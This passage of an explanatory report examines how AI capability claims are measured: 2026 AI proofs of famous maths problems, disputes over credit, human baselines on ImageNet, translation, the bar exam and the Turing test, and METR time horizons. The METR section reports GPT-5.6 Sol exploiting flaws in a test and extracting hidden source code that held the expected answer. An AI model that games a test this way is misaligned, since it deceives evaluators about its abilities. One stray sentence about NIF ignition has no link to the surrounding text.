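The tally also leaves out failed attempts. In January a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had run Gemini on 700 of the problems marked "open". Gemini solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more. In May another DeepMind team announced that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 problems without help, "at the per-problem cost of a few hundred dollars". If that is the cost of each attempt, each resolved problem cost about 39 times as much (353/9), or on the order of $10,000. That is still cheap for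 a research result, but the claim that AI solves Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars would leave out the 2.5% success rate.

### The unit distance problem, May 2026

The unit distance problem is to find how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős conjectured in 1946 that the number grows only slightly faster than $n$, and mathematicians generally believed him. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had found a counterexample. The model used tools from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem.

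People had developed those tools over many decades, and the model supplied the construction and the idea of looking for it there. Nine leading mathematicians checked the result and wrote a companion paper that commented on the proof and streamlined it. One of them, Timothy Gowers, who holds a Fields Medal, mathematics' best-known prize, wrote that he would have recommended the model's paper to a top journal "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted it.

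Gowers later acknowledged that the model had relied on "highly non-trivial mathematics produced by humans", but thought that no human should get credit for the solution. That seems right, because human mathematicians rely on earlier theorems too. Using published methods doesn't weaken the claim that a model solved a problem, but the claim fails if the answer itself had already been published, as in October 2025.

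### A better bound on the zeta zeros, August 2026

The Riemann zeta function is a formula closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. It equals zero at infinitely many inputs, called its zeros. The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the zeros that matter for the primes lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them lie on it. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reported that an unreleased version of Claude had raised the bound to 67.2%.

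Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who isn't a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself. Two of them developed the key ideas, 13 fed ideas to those two, 30 tried for new ideas and failed, 13 checked the arguments, and two helped to write the paper. After that, Sumner mostly offered encouragement such as "keep going". The effort used 31 million output tokens. At $80 per million, the price ARC Prize assumed when it last estimated o3's costs, that would be about $2,500, not counting input tokens.

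Claude's proof drew heavily on earlier work, combining recent papers by Baluyot, Goldston, Suriajaya and Turnage-Butterbaugh with a paper Bombieri published in 2000. Two Anthropic mathematicians studied the proof and wrote a short version for experts, and another employee worked with Claude on a machine-checkable version. Two outside specialists examined the paper, including Goldston, whose work it built on.

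Raising the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2% isn't progress towards proving the Riemann hypothesis, though some readers took it that way. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* explains that even a proof for 100% of the zeros would leave the hypothesis open, because a sparse set of exceptions among infinitely many zeros can make up 0% of the total. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, saw "no pathway" from these methods to the hypothesis, though he thought the result contained a genuinely new idea. He also praised Anthropic's restraint. The company had written that it didn't expect the techniques to lead to a proof, so the misreading came from the percentage rather than the announcement.

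Scientific American was right that these methods had left the hypothesis "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". But anyone who read that as a forecast was wrong, because a proof arrived about three months later.

### Navier–Stokes, September 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. One of them asks whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can "blow up", reaching infinite speed at some point in a finite time. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model, more capable than GPT-6 Astra, had proved that a blow-up can happen.

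The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that roughly 10,000 agents ran at once for about 88 hours, equivalent to about a century of continuous work for one agent. OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars". The agents worked largely on their own once started, so the main human contribution was the decision to spend that much on this problem.

According to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*, a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems prompted OpenAI's researchers to set the new model to work on the remaining ones on 1 September. Such a rumour is useful because it suggests that spending heavily on computing might pay off. Barreto and Price had found something similar on a small scale. GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they misled it into thinking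 the problem was easier.

The people behind the rumour were Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They had been using language models, including OpenAI's Codex, to extend an approach by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Tao (2026) described that approach as repeatedly adding small, rapidly varying corrections to a flow so that its slower parts amplify each new correction until it takes over. Alpöge and Buckmaster used it to prove blow-up for several related equations with a smooth outside force, and released their papers early, with machine-checkable proofs.

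Buckmaster then asked whether OpenAI's model had trained on, or had access to, the drafts he and Alpöge had put into Codex. He wrote that he didn't know and was "not accusing anyone of anything". OpenAI answered that no person or AI system had searched user data for the proof and that nobody there had seen the pair's work before its release. At first it also acknowledged that it couldn't rule out an indirect effect, because de-identified data from their usage might have helped improve its models. A day later it told the *New York Times* that any influence from Buckmaster's recent prompts was "impossible", according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*. Outsiders can't check either statement. Buckmaster also alleged that someone at OpenAI had pressed to leave Alpöge off as an author because of his employer. OpenAI disputes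 his account of those conversations.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the two approaches "appear to be different". If so, the proof didn't draw on the pair's unpublished work, although the rumour about that work led OpenAI to attempt it.

OpenAI had not published the proof when it briefed reporters. Later, readers had both a written proof and a version in Lean, a language in which every step of an argument is explicit enough for a program to check. Torres (2026), in *No. 035*, a newsletter on AI and science, summarises an October paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. The Lean proof establishes the theorem, but it doesn't confirm that the explanation a mathematician would read is correct.

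### The Riemann hypothesis, November 2026

On 20 November Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and the broader generalised Riemann hypothesis, written in about 17 million lines of Lean. Claude's version in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, and TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* quotes Alpöge calling it a "massive, unreadable travesty of 'slop.'"

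This result needed far more expert guidance than the others. Alpöge had worked with Claude for months. By his account, he was trying to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and he guided Claude to the right place to try them on the full problem. After that, he wrote, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Most of the hundreds of results OpenAI released in October had come from a single prompt. Tao considered one of them, on a weaker statement called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years. Even so, he predicted only that humans and AI together might prove the full Riemann hypothesis by 2050.

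Headline writers divided the credit in different ways. Forshaw (2026) is titled *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, while ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credited a person "with AI's help". "AI's proof" leaves out months of direction by a specialist, and "help" understates the role of a system that did the last and hardest part. The Clay Mathematics Institute has a similar difficulty. Its president, Martin Bridson, said that the prize rules date from before AI and that the institute hadn't yet decided whether to pay.

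Checking the proof was quick. Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London had listed four things to check in any Lean proof from an AI: whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the statement it is supposed to prove, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean itself. Within a day of the release, the groups that maintain Lean and its shared library, Mathlib, reported that two separate tools had matched the theorem to the statement of the hypothesis already in Mathlib, and that several independently written checkers had accepted the proof. Because the statement came from the library, Alpöge couldn't have shaped it to suit his result. The academies' definition of ignition protected the public in the same way when NIF finally met it.

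The same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several readers had used AI models to find problems in it.

Formal checking establishes whether the theorem is true, but not why. One expert who read Alpöge's outline told *Transformation*, Quanta Magazine's weekly column on mathematics and AI, that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization". Alpöge intends to write a readable version once he has simplified the argument.

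### The invariant subspace problem, December 2026

The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded operator on a Hilbert space must map some smaller closed subspace, other than the single point zero, into itself. A Hilbert space extends ordinary geometry, with its lengths and angles, to infinitely many dimensions, and an operator is a rule that moves the space's points around in a regular way. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic released a paper with an operator that maps no such subspace into itself, so the answer is no.

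Antipov (2026), in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("5 pages against a century of research"), credits Claude with the solution to the invariant subspace problem, presented in a five-page paper. This is close to the truth. An internal Claude model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers read it, confirmed it and improved the presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch and ran it through three separate checkers, all of which accepted it.

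The audit also confirmed that the formal statement concerns Hilbert spaces, not the wider class of Banach spaces, where mathematicians had known counterexamples for decades. If the statement had been about Banach spaces, the proof could have passed every automatic check, and an old result would have been presented as the solution to a famous problem. The wording of the theorem is therefore the part of a machine-checked proof that most needs human review.

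### Is a solved problem a good measure?

Three days after the Navier–Stokes announcement, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration, reproduced in full in Tao's *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark. They argued that famous problems are landmarks, and that solving one used to be "a certain sign of new insights". Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the solution until students could learn it from a textbook. Solving problems was therefore "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. If machines produce true-or-false verdicts faster than people can absorb them, solving problems is no longer a reliable sign of understanding. The medallists also criticised rushed announcements that leave no time for a proper write-up or for citing earlier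 work. By 16 September, more than 7,200 people had signed the declaration.

Their argument resembles Bean and colleagues' finding that the metrics in AI benchmarks often poorly represent the phenomenon they are meant to measure. The Riemann proof, which came two months later, is the clearest example of the separation the medallists feared, since the theorem is now proved but nobody understands the proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked that month's AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. He placed a readable proof of blow-up for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, first and the Lean-only Riemann proof last.

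Before the OpenAI announcement, Tao (2026) feared that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem would spoil it as a source of further advances. Engineers already simulate fluids well, so knowing whether solutions to the equations can blow up would change little in weather forecasting. He thought the problem's value lay in the methods people would develop while trying to solve it.

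Within days of the unit distance result, mathematicians were applying related techniques to other problems, and four of them, including Bloom, disproved a version of another old Erdős conjecture. Whether an AI proof adds to understanding seems to depend on how short and readable it is, and on whether someone takes the trouble to digest it.

Gowers agreed with much of the letter but declined to sign it. He disclosed that he has had early, free access to OpenAI's models but no payment. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) argues that mathematicians lie on a spectrum from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. He felt the letter seemed to call his own temperament wrong. He had made the same argument in an essay about 25 years earlier, so neither his view nor the disagreement is a reaction to AI.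 That weakens any suspicion that the medallists changed the standard after machines had met it, but it also shows that "understanding is the goal" was never the whole profession's view.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully digested, and that what counts as understanding has changed before, for example with computer-assisted proofs. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results, but notes that universities and journals have rewarded output for decades. He argues that it would be strange to build institutions around counting papers and then blame machines for producing them efficiently.

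Nguyen's point is strongest where people need to know only that a statement is true. Many published results assume the Riemann hypothesis, and they now hold without that assumption, whether or not anybody can explain the proof. Doğan's point is a fair test of consistency, since a department that discounts machine proofs because they add no understanding would have to judge its own staff's publications by the same standard.

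Grant Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, accepts the medallists' premise in *If math is more than proof* (2026). To replace the old measure, he proposes that mathematicians define a "motivated explanation" and give new and compelling ones the kind of academic credit that proofs of open problems have had. The proposal would be fairest if mathematicians settled the definition before AI systems start producing such explanations, because otherwise every success will prompt a dispute about whether it counts.

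The solved problems remain strong evidence that models can find proofs that had defeated experts, but much weaker evidence that AI can advance a field as a leading mathematician does, which includes choosing the questions and teaching others the ideas. *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) quotes Buckmaster calling September's events "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment", after the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. The comparison fits a contest over who solves a problem first, but it fits the rest of mathematics less well because chess has fixed rules and a definite winner.

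### Who signs the proof

Bylines are the one place where a paper formally records who did what, and the main organisations in the field follow incompatible rules.

| Organisation or declaration | Who signs | What the byline alone leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Leiden Declaration | people only, who must disclose any use of AI | how much the model contributed |
| OpenAI, since its May result | "OpenAI" | the employees who chose the problem and checked the work |
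| Anthropic | Claude | the people who prompted it and confirmed the result |
| Google DeepMind | its researchers and their academic co-authors | how much the model contributed |
| Hexagon, a new server for mathematics papers | a person who takes responsibility, often as "Contributed by" | little, because contributors must also disclose how much AI wrote and how much they understand |

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorses and thousands of mathematicians have signed, is the closest thing to an agreed standard. It reserves credit and responsibility for humans. David Holmes, one of its authors, told Quanta that an author traditionally had the idea, wrote the text, could answer questions about the work and would be embarrassed by a mistake. A language model can't fill all of those roles, so Holmes and his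 colleagues don't list one as an author.

The unit distance result is hard to fit to that rule. If no human had the idea, a human byline credits someone for work they didn't do, and Gowers thinks nobody should have that credit. But when Quanta asked about one of OpenAI's papers, a spokesperson said the work came "from everyone at OpenAI", which doesn't tell readers who would answer for an error. Alpöge posted the Riemann proof on his own website under his own name, although his employer lists Claude as the author of its papers. His byline happens to suit the result, which depended heavily on his guidance.

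About half of new mathematics papers now disclose some use of AI, but Johannes Schmitt, who also co-wrote the Leiden Declaration, told Quanta that some authors hide it. He described long technical papers, written outside their authors' fields, that show the usual signs of AI writing and don't mention it. Hexagon's question about understanding is harder to evade than a disclosure rule, because a colleague can ask the contributor to explain the proof.

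## Which humans "human level" refers to

Most capability milestones compare an AI's score with people's. The human score depends on who took the test and under what conditions, and on whether the report gives the average score, the best score, or (as on ARC-AGI-3) the median score of those who finished. An exception is a proof of an open problem, which needs no human baseline because nobody had solved the problem before.

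### Two annotators and ImageNet

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs. From 2010 to 2017 research groups competed each year to sort its pictures into 1,000 categories, including about 120 breeds of dog. A system got five guesses per picture, and its "top-5 error" was the share of pictures for which all five were wrong. The winning error fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014, so people began to ask how well a human would do.

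*ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) based its human error rates on two people. One practised on 500 pictures and then labelled 1,500 test pictures, with 13 example photographs of every category to refer to. That person got 5.1% wrong, compared with 6.8% for GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, on the same pictures. The other practised on only 100 pictures, labelled 258 and got 12.0% wrong, about twice GoogLeNet's 5.8%. Nearly half of the second person's mistakes came from overlooking the correct category. Whether GoogLeNet did better than a human therefore depended on the annotator.

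The lower figure, 5.1%, became "human performance". *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (February 2015) reported an error of 4.94%, which the Microsoft team behind it believed was the first published result to beat people on this test. But the human figure comes from 76 mistakes in 1,500 pictures, so its 95% range runs from about 4.0% to 6.2%, too wide to distinguish the two results. The team explained where the 5.1% came from and warned that its result didn't show that machines see better than people in general.

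The weak baseline mattered only briefly. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) gives the winning error for 2017 as 2.25%. That is lower than even the two annotators' combined error of 2.4% on the 204 pictures both had labelled, counting a picture as correct if either got it right.

The labels that systems are scored against also contain errors. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) re-labelled the images that researchers use for testing and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. Correcting them raised the measured accuracy of language models that handle images by 5 to 6%, but that of conventional image classifiers by at most 1.2%. The conventional classifiers had probably learned some of the labelling mistakes in training, so the original labels understated the accuracy of the newer language models most.

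### Chinese–English translation in 2018

Hassan, Aue and colleagues (2018) announced in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* that a Microsoft system had matched professional translators. Bilingual crowd workers saw one Chinese sentence and one English translation at a time, and rated from 0 to 100 how accurately the English conveyed the meaning. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the machine's scores and the human translators'. They wrote that the result applied only to that set of news texts and didn't mean the translations were free of errors.

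Failing to find a difference isn't the same as finding that two things are equal. If each side receives $n$ independent ratings, a standard test notices only gaps larger than about

$$1.96\sqrt{2/n}$$

standard deviations. That is 0.2 with 200 ratings and 0.06 with 2,000, so under this definition a smaller study makes parity easier to claim.

Other researchers re-ran the comparison with different texts and judges. Some of the Chinese sentences in the test had been translated from English news, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) found evidence against parity when it counted only texts originally written in Chinese. Professional translators also told human work from machine work more reliably than non-experts did. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports that the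 professional translations contained significantly fewer errors, and that the verdict changed when judges saw the sentences in context. Someone who sees one sentence at a time can't notice that a name or a technical term changes halfway through an article.

Hassan and colleagues had followed what was then considered good practice, so the fault lay more with the field's methods than with them. The 2020 recommendations include using professional translators as judges, showing them whole documents and testing only on texts originally written in the source language. None of this is evidence about today's translation systems, which are far newer than the one Microsoft tested.

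### GPT-4 and the bar exam

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it announced that the model had passed a simulated US bar exam with a score in the top 10% of test takers (298 out of 400). *Re-Evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (Martínez, 2024) compared the same score with different test takers.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th percentile | 95th | 69th |
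| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

OpenAI gave no source for its percentile, but the number matches a chart from a February sitting in Illinois. Most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. In February 2021, Illinois had 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-timers. (Martínez's abstract puts GPT-4 at the 48th percentile of those who passed, but that is the value his own chart gives for a score of 300.)

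The 68th percentile is the most direct correction, because OpenAI's claim was about test takers. The 45th is better for comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, but it is less certain because the exam's organisers don't publish percentiles, so Martínez had to assume that scores follow a bell curve. According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first tested GPT-4 on the exam rejected his lower estimate.

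Eric Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice result on the bar exam almost exactly, with 75.6% of answers correct against the original 75.7%. The essay score is less reliable, because the lawyers who marked the essays had no official marking guide, reported no training as bar examiners and at first knew that they were marking a machine's answers. But GPT-4 scored 28 points above the usual pass mark of 270, so the claim that it passed is fairly safe.

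This dispute matters less for newer models on multiple-choice papers. *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025) compared models with the top scorers in four Indian law exams, a much harder baseline than the average candidate, and Gemini 2.5 Pro beat them on all four. On written papers, five advocates mostly preferred the human answers on legal procedure and leading cases, and were split on ethics.

Reports on essay exams can still compare models with humans in different ways. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), eight models and 42 students answered Thai bar questions with a pass mark of 15 out of 30. The paper counts two models (25%) and 15 students (36%) as passing, and notes that the models could also be described as level with the median student. But the model scores it lists include 20, 20 and 16, so three models (38%) passed. A pass rate across models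 isn't very informative, since a person who needs a legal essay can pick the best model. The best two came within a point of the second-best student.

A model can look more capable when it is compared with all applicants instead of only the successful ones. *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025) describes an AI model that took the entrance exam for student-run law journals. At one school it ranked 131st of 291 applicants, ahead of more than half of them but behind everyone the journal accepted.

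### The Turing test in 2014 and 2026

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He predicted that within about 50 years an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of getting it right after five minutes. In June 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman persuaded 33% of the judges at a contest that it was human. The organiser, Kevin Warwick, announced that it had passed the test, treating Turing's forecast as a pass mark. The program posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave judges a reason to excuse its poor English and gaps in its knowledge.

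Jones and Bergen (2026) set a higher bar in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*. In each game, a judge chatted with one person and one machine at the same time for up to five minutes. A model passed if judges picked the real person no more often than chance would predict. Jones and Bergen fixed their hypotheses in advance and recruited 126 students and 158 paid online workers, who played 1,023 games. The table gives the share of games in which the judge took the machine for the human.

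| System | Students as judges | Paid workers as judges |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with a persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without a persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 without a persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based 1960s chatbot | 18% | 27% |

ELIZA's results make Goostman's 33% look unimpressive, although the formats differed. The persona was a set of instructions to act like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen chose it after an exploratory study of five prompts, so the models had human help in imitating a person. Without the persona, they failed with the student judges.

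Like Microsoft's definition of parity, the pass rule lets a system succeed when there is too little data to show that it did worse than humans. GPT-4.5 without a persona won 42% of its games with the paid workers, but technically passed because 76 games were too few to rule out chance. Jones and Bergen recognised the problem, so they included ELIZA to check that judges could spot a weak machine, and added a stricter test of whether a model won significantly more than half its games. GPT-4.5 with a persona did so in both groups, which is strong evidence that it could pass as human in a short chat more often than the people it competed against.

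Passing the Turing test is weaker evidence of intelligence than of seeming human, because judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, thinks the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness". Another 205 paid workers played 15-minute games, and the university reports that models passed at that length too.

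In the same researchers' earlier *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), each judge spoke to only one partner. Judges took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, which is no worse than chance, but they took real people for humans 67% of the time. Whether GPT-4 passed therefore depends on whether it is compared with chance or with real people.

### The average team or any team

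In 2025 Epoch AI asked about forty strong mathematics students and specialists to attempt 23 problems from its FrontierMath benchmark. According to *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, they worked in eight teams for four and a half hours, with internet access but no AI, and competed for prizes of up to $1,000. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and at least one team solved 35%. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, more than the average team but less than the teams combined.

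The human average understates what a well-chosen team could do, because no team had specialists in all four advanced subjects. The combined human score has the opposite bias, since it gives people eight tries at each problem while the model had one. Epoch AI also tried adjusting for the different mix of difficulty in the 23 problems and the full benchmark, which raised the human figures to about 30% and 52%. The same adjustment gave o4-mini 37%, but it had scored 19% on the full benchmark, so Epoch AI didn't trust the method.

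The argument over which human figure to use for FrontierMath is now mostly historical. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4, a set of harder problems that Epoch AI released after the competition. That is higher than any of the human teams' figures.

A "best human" baseline rises with the number of people who try, just as pass@k rises with the number of attempts. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests judgement in designing AI experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as its baseline. Reports that use such a baseline should give the number of human attempts, just as they should give the number of AI attempts.

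Ratings can hide an uneven record. In *ALE-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of programming contests, o4-mini's rating put it in the top 11.8% of human competitors, but its average performance put it only in the top 22.3%. It produced outstanding solutions slightly more often than people with the same rating, but it reached an ordinary standard on only 32.5% of problems, compared with 56.2% for those people.

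### Time, tools and preparation

*HumanVQA* measured how much testing conditions matter in a controlled experiment. Its 153 participants answered questions about pictures. They saw each picture either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and read the question either before or after it. Those who saw the picture for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 66.9% right, and 13 of 20 models beat them. Those who read the question first and had unlimited time with the picture got 81.0% right, and six models beat them.

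The researchers recommend the second arrangement as the standard because it is closest to how the models take the test. It still doesn't measure the limit of human ability. On a benchmark of small details in large photographs, participants reached only 60.6% at best, though the benchmark's makers had reported 98.95% for people. Participants couldn't zoom in on the fixed-size pictures, so some details may have been impossible to see.

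How much preparation and help people should get depends on the claim. *TasteVal* paid 24 experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, to study the relevant field for 4 to 16 hours before they began. They weren't allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. That is a demanding baseline for the claim that AI matches specialists. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) paid 424 online workers £15 an hour, and they spent about three minutes on each question. They could use the internet and AI tools, provided they didn't rely on AI alone. Their score is a reasonable measure of how well people now work, but not of how well they would work without AI.

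*STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks evaluators to justify their choice of human statistic if it is neither the mean nor the measure they used for the AI. It asks developers with no human baseline to explain why and offer another reference point, such as expert judgement.

Instead of tying "human level" to whoever happened to take a test, Romero and colleagues would rate each question by the share $p$ of the world's population that could answer it. The question's level is $-\log_B p$, so with a base $B$ of 10, one person in ten could answer a level 1 question and one in a hundred a level 2 question. Since nobody can test a sample of the whole world on every benchmark, they ask a language model to estimate $p$ from the results and demographics of the people who did take a test. The estimates were fairly accurate when the researchers used a subgroup's results to predict those of the full sample, but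 that doesn't test the much larger extrapolation to the world's population. On their scales, current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities, a difference that a single "human level" would hide.

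## Pass marks and the choice of tasks

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates models by time horizon instead of by score. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long the task takes skilled people. That success rate is the pass mark, and raising it from 50% to 80% cut the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 from more than two hours to 25 minutes.

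### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) and explains the current version in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The method has five steps.

1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. According to emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, they earned extra for speed or success and had to stop after eight hours.
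2. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates.
3. The agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR plots the agent's success against the logarithm of task length and fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from near 100% on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones.
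5. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

Step 2 excludes everyone who failed, so a task that most people failed can look as short as one that everybody finished. This understates what a model has done by solving the harder task. METR thinks its times are probably too long, however, because its recruits start each task without knowing the project, and a professional who knew it would work faster.

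If $t$ is the length of a task, $h_{50}$ the 50% horizon and $b$ the slope of the curve, the predicted success rate is

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h_{50})^{b}}.$$

The odds of success are therefore $(h_{50}/t)^b$. At a success rate of 80% the odds are 4 to 1, so $(h_{50}/h_{80})^b=4$, and

$$h_{80}=h_{50}\times\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/b}.$$

With $b=1$, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A model with a 50% horizon of eight hours has an 80% horizon of two hours, and 80% horizons reach eight hours two doublings later. If horizons double every four months, a company that chooses the 50% pass mark can announce "AI does a day's work" eight months sooner than if it had chosen 80%. If they double every seven months, it can do so 14 months sooner.

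Real curves are often a little flatter than that. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quoted METR's results for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. The ratio of 5.5 implies a slope of about 0.8 and a delay of about two and a half doublings. Extending the same curve to a 99% pass mark would give GPT-5 a horizon of about 30 seconds. That figure is unreliable, and METR doesn't publish 99% horizons. Measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could change the result completely. METR expects horizons at higher pass marks to grow at a similar rate, because the 50% and 80% trends have been very similar.

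A 50% success rate can also combine tasks that a model always completes with tasks that it never does. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would get a user through at most about two-thirds of these tasks.

### The latest figures and their error bars

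The 50% horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. Growth has since sped up. METR published its latest update in November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, puts GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a working week and the doubling time at about 3.6 months.

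The error bars have grown too. In February METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or over a year of progress at the recent pace. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she doesn't "take the specific number literally", because the suite has few very long tasks, many of them with guessed human completion times, and the best models solve nearly all of it. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measurements took people eight hours or less. In May METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

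The working-week figure therefore depends on the new tasks in the November suite, which METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's write-up of the update, warns that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

A forum post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, shows how much the longest tasks matter. It estimates Astra's time horizon when the model can't write out its reasoning first. The available tests were mostly short, and the fitted curve gave 150 minutes. Adding ten invented benchmarks of tasks lasting 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail them all, cut the estimate to about 19 minutes, although Astra's results on the real tests hadn't changed.

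Equal multiples of human time don't add equal difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Moving from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. GPT-5's 80% horizon falls within the 2-to-30-minute range, where a slight change in ability can change the horizon a lot.

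Cheating can also change the result. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that its time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted runs in which the model exploited flaws in the test. In one task Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. Its detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had tested in the same basic harness. (OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's account before publication, but it is hardly flattering to the company.)

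### What counts as done

Charts of METR's results circulate widely, often with the suggestion that AI will soon replace office workers. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* disputes that reading, and so does METR. An eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can do any eight hours of a professional's work. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and a result that a program can score. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks, not as a single thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR has also found that agents' success falls substantially when someone judges the whole piece of work instead of running automatic tests.

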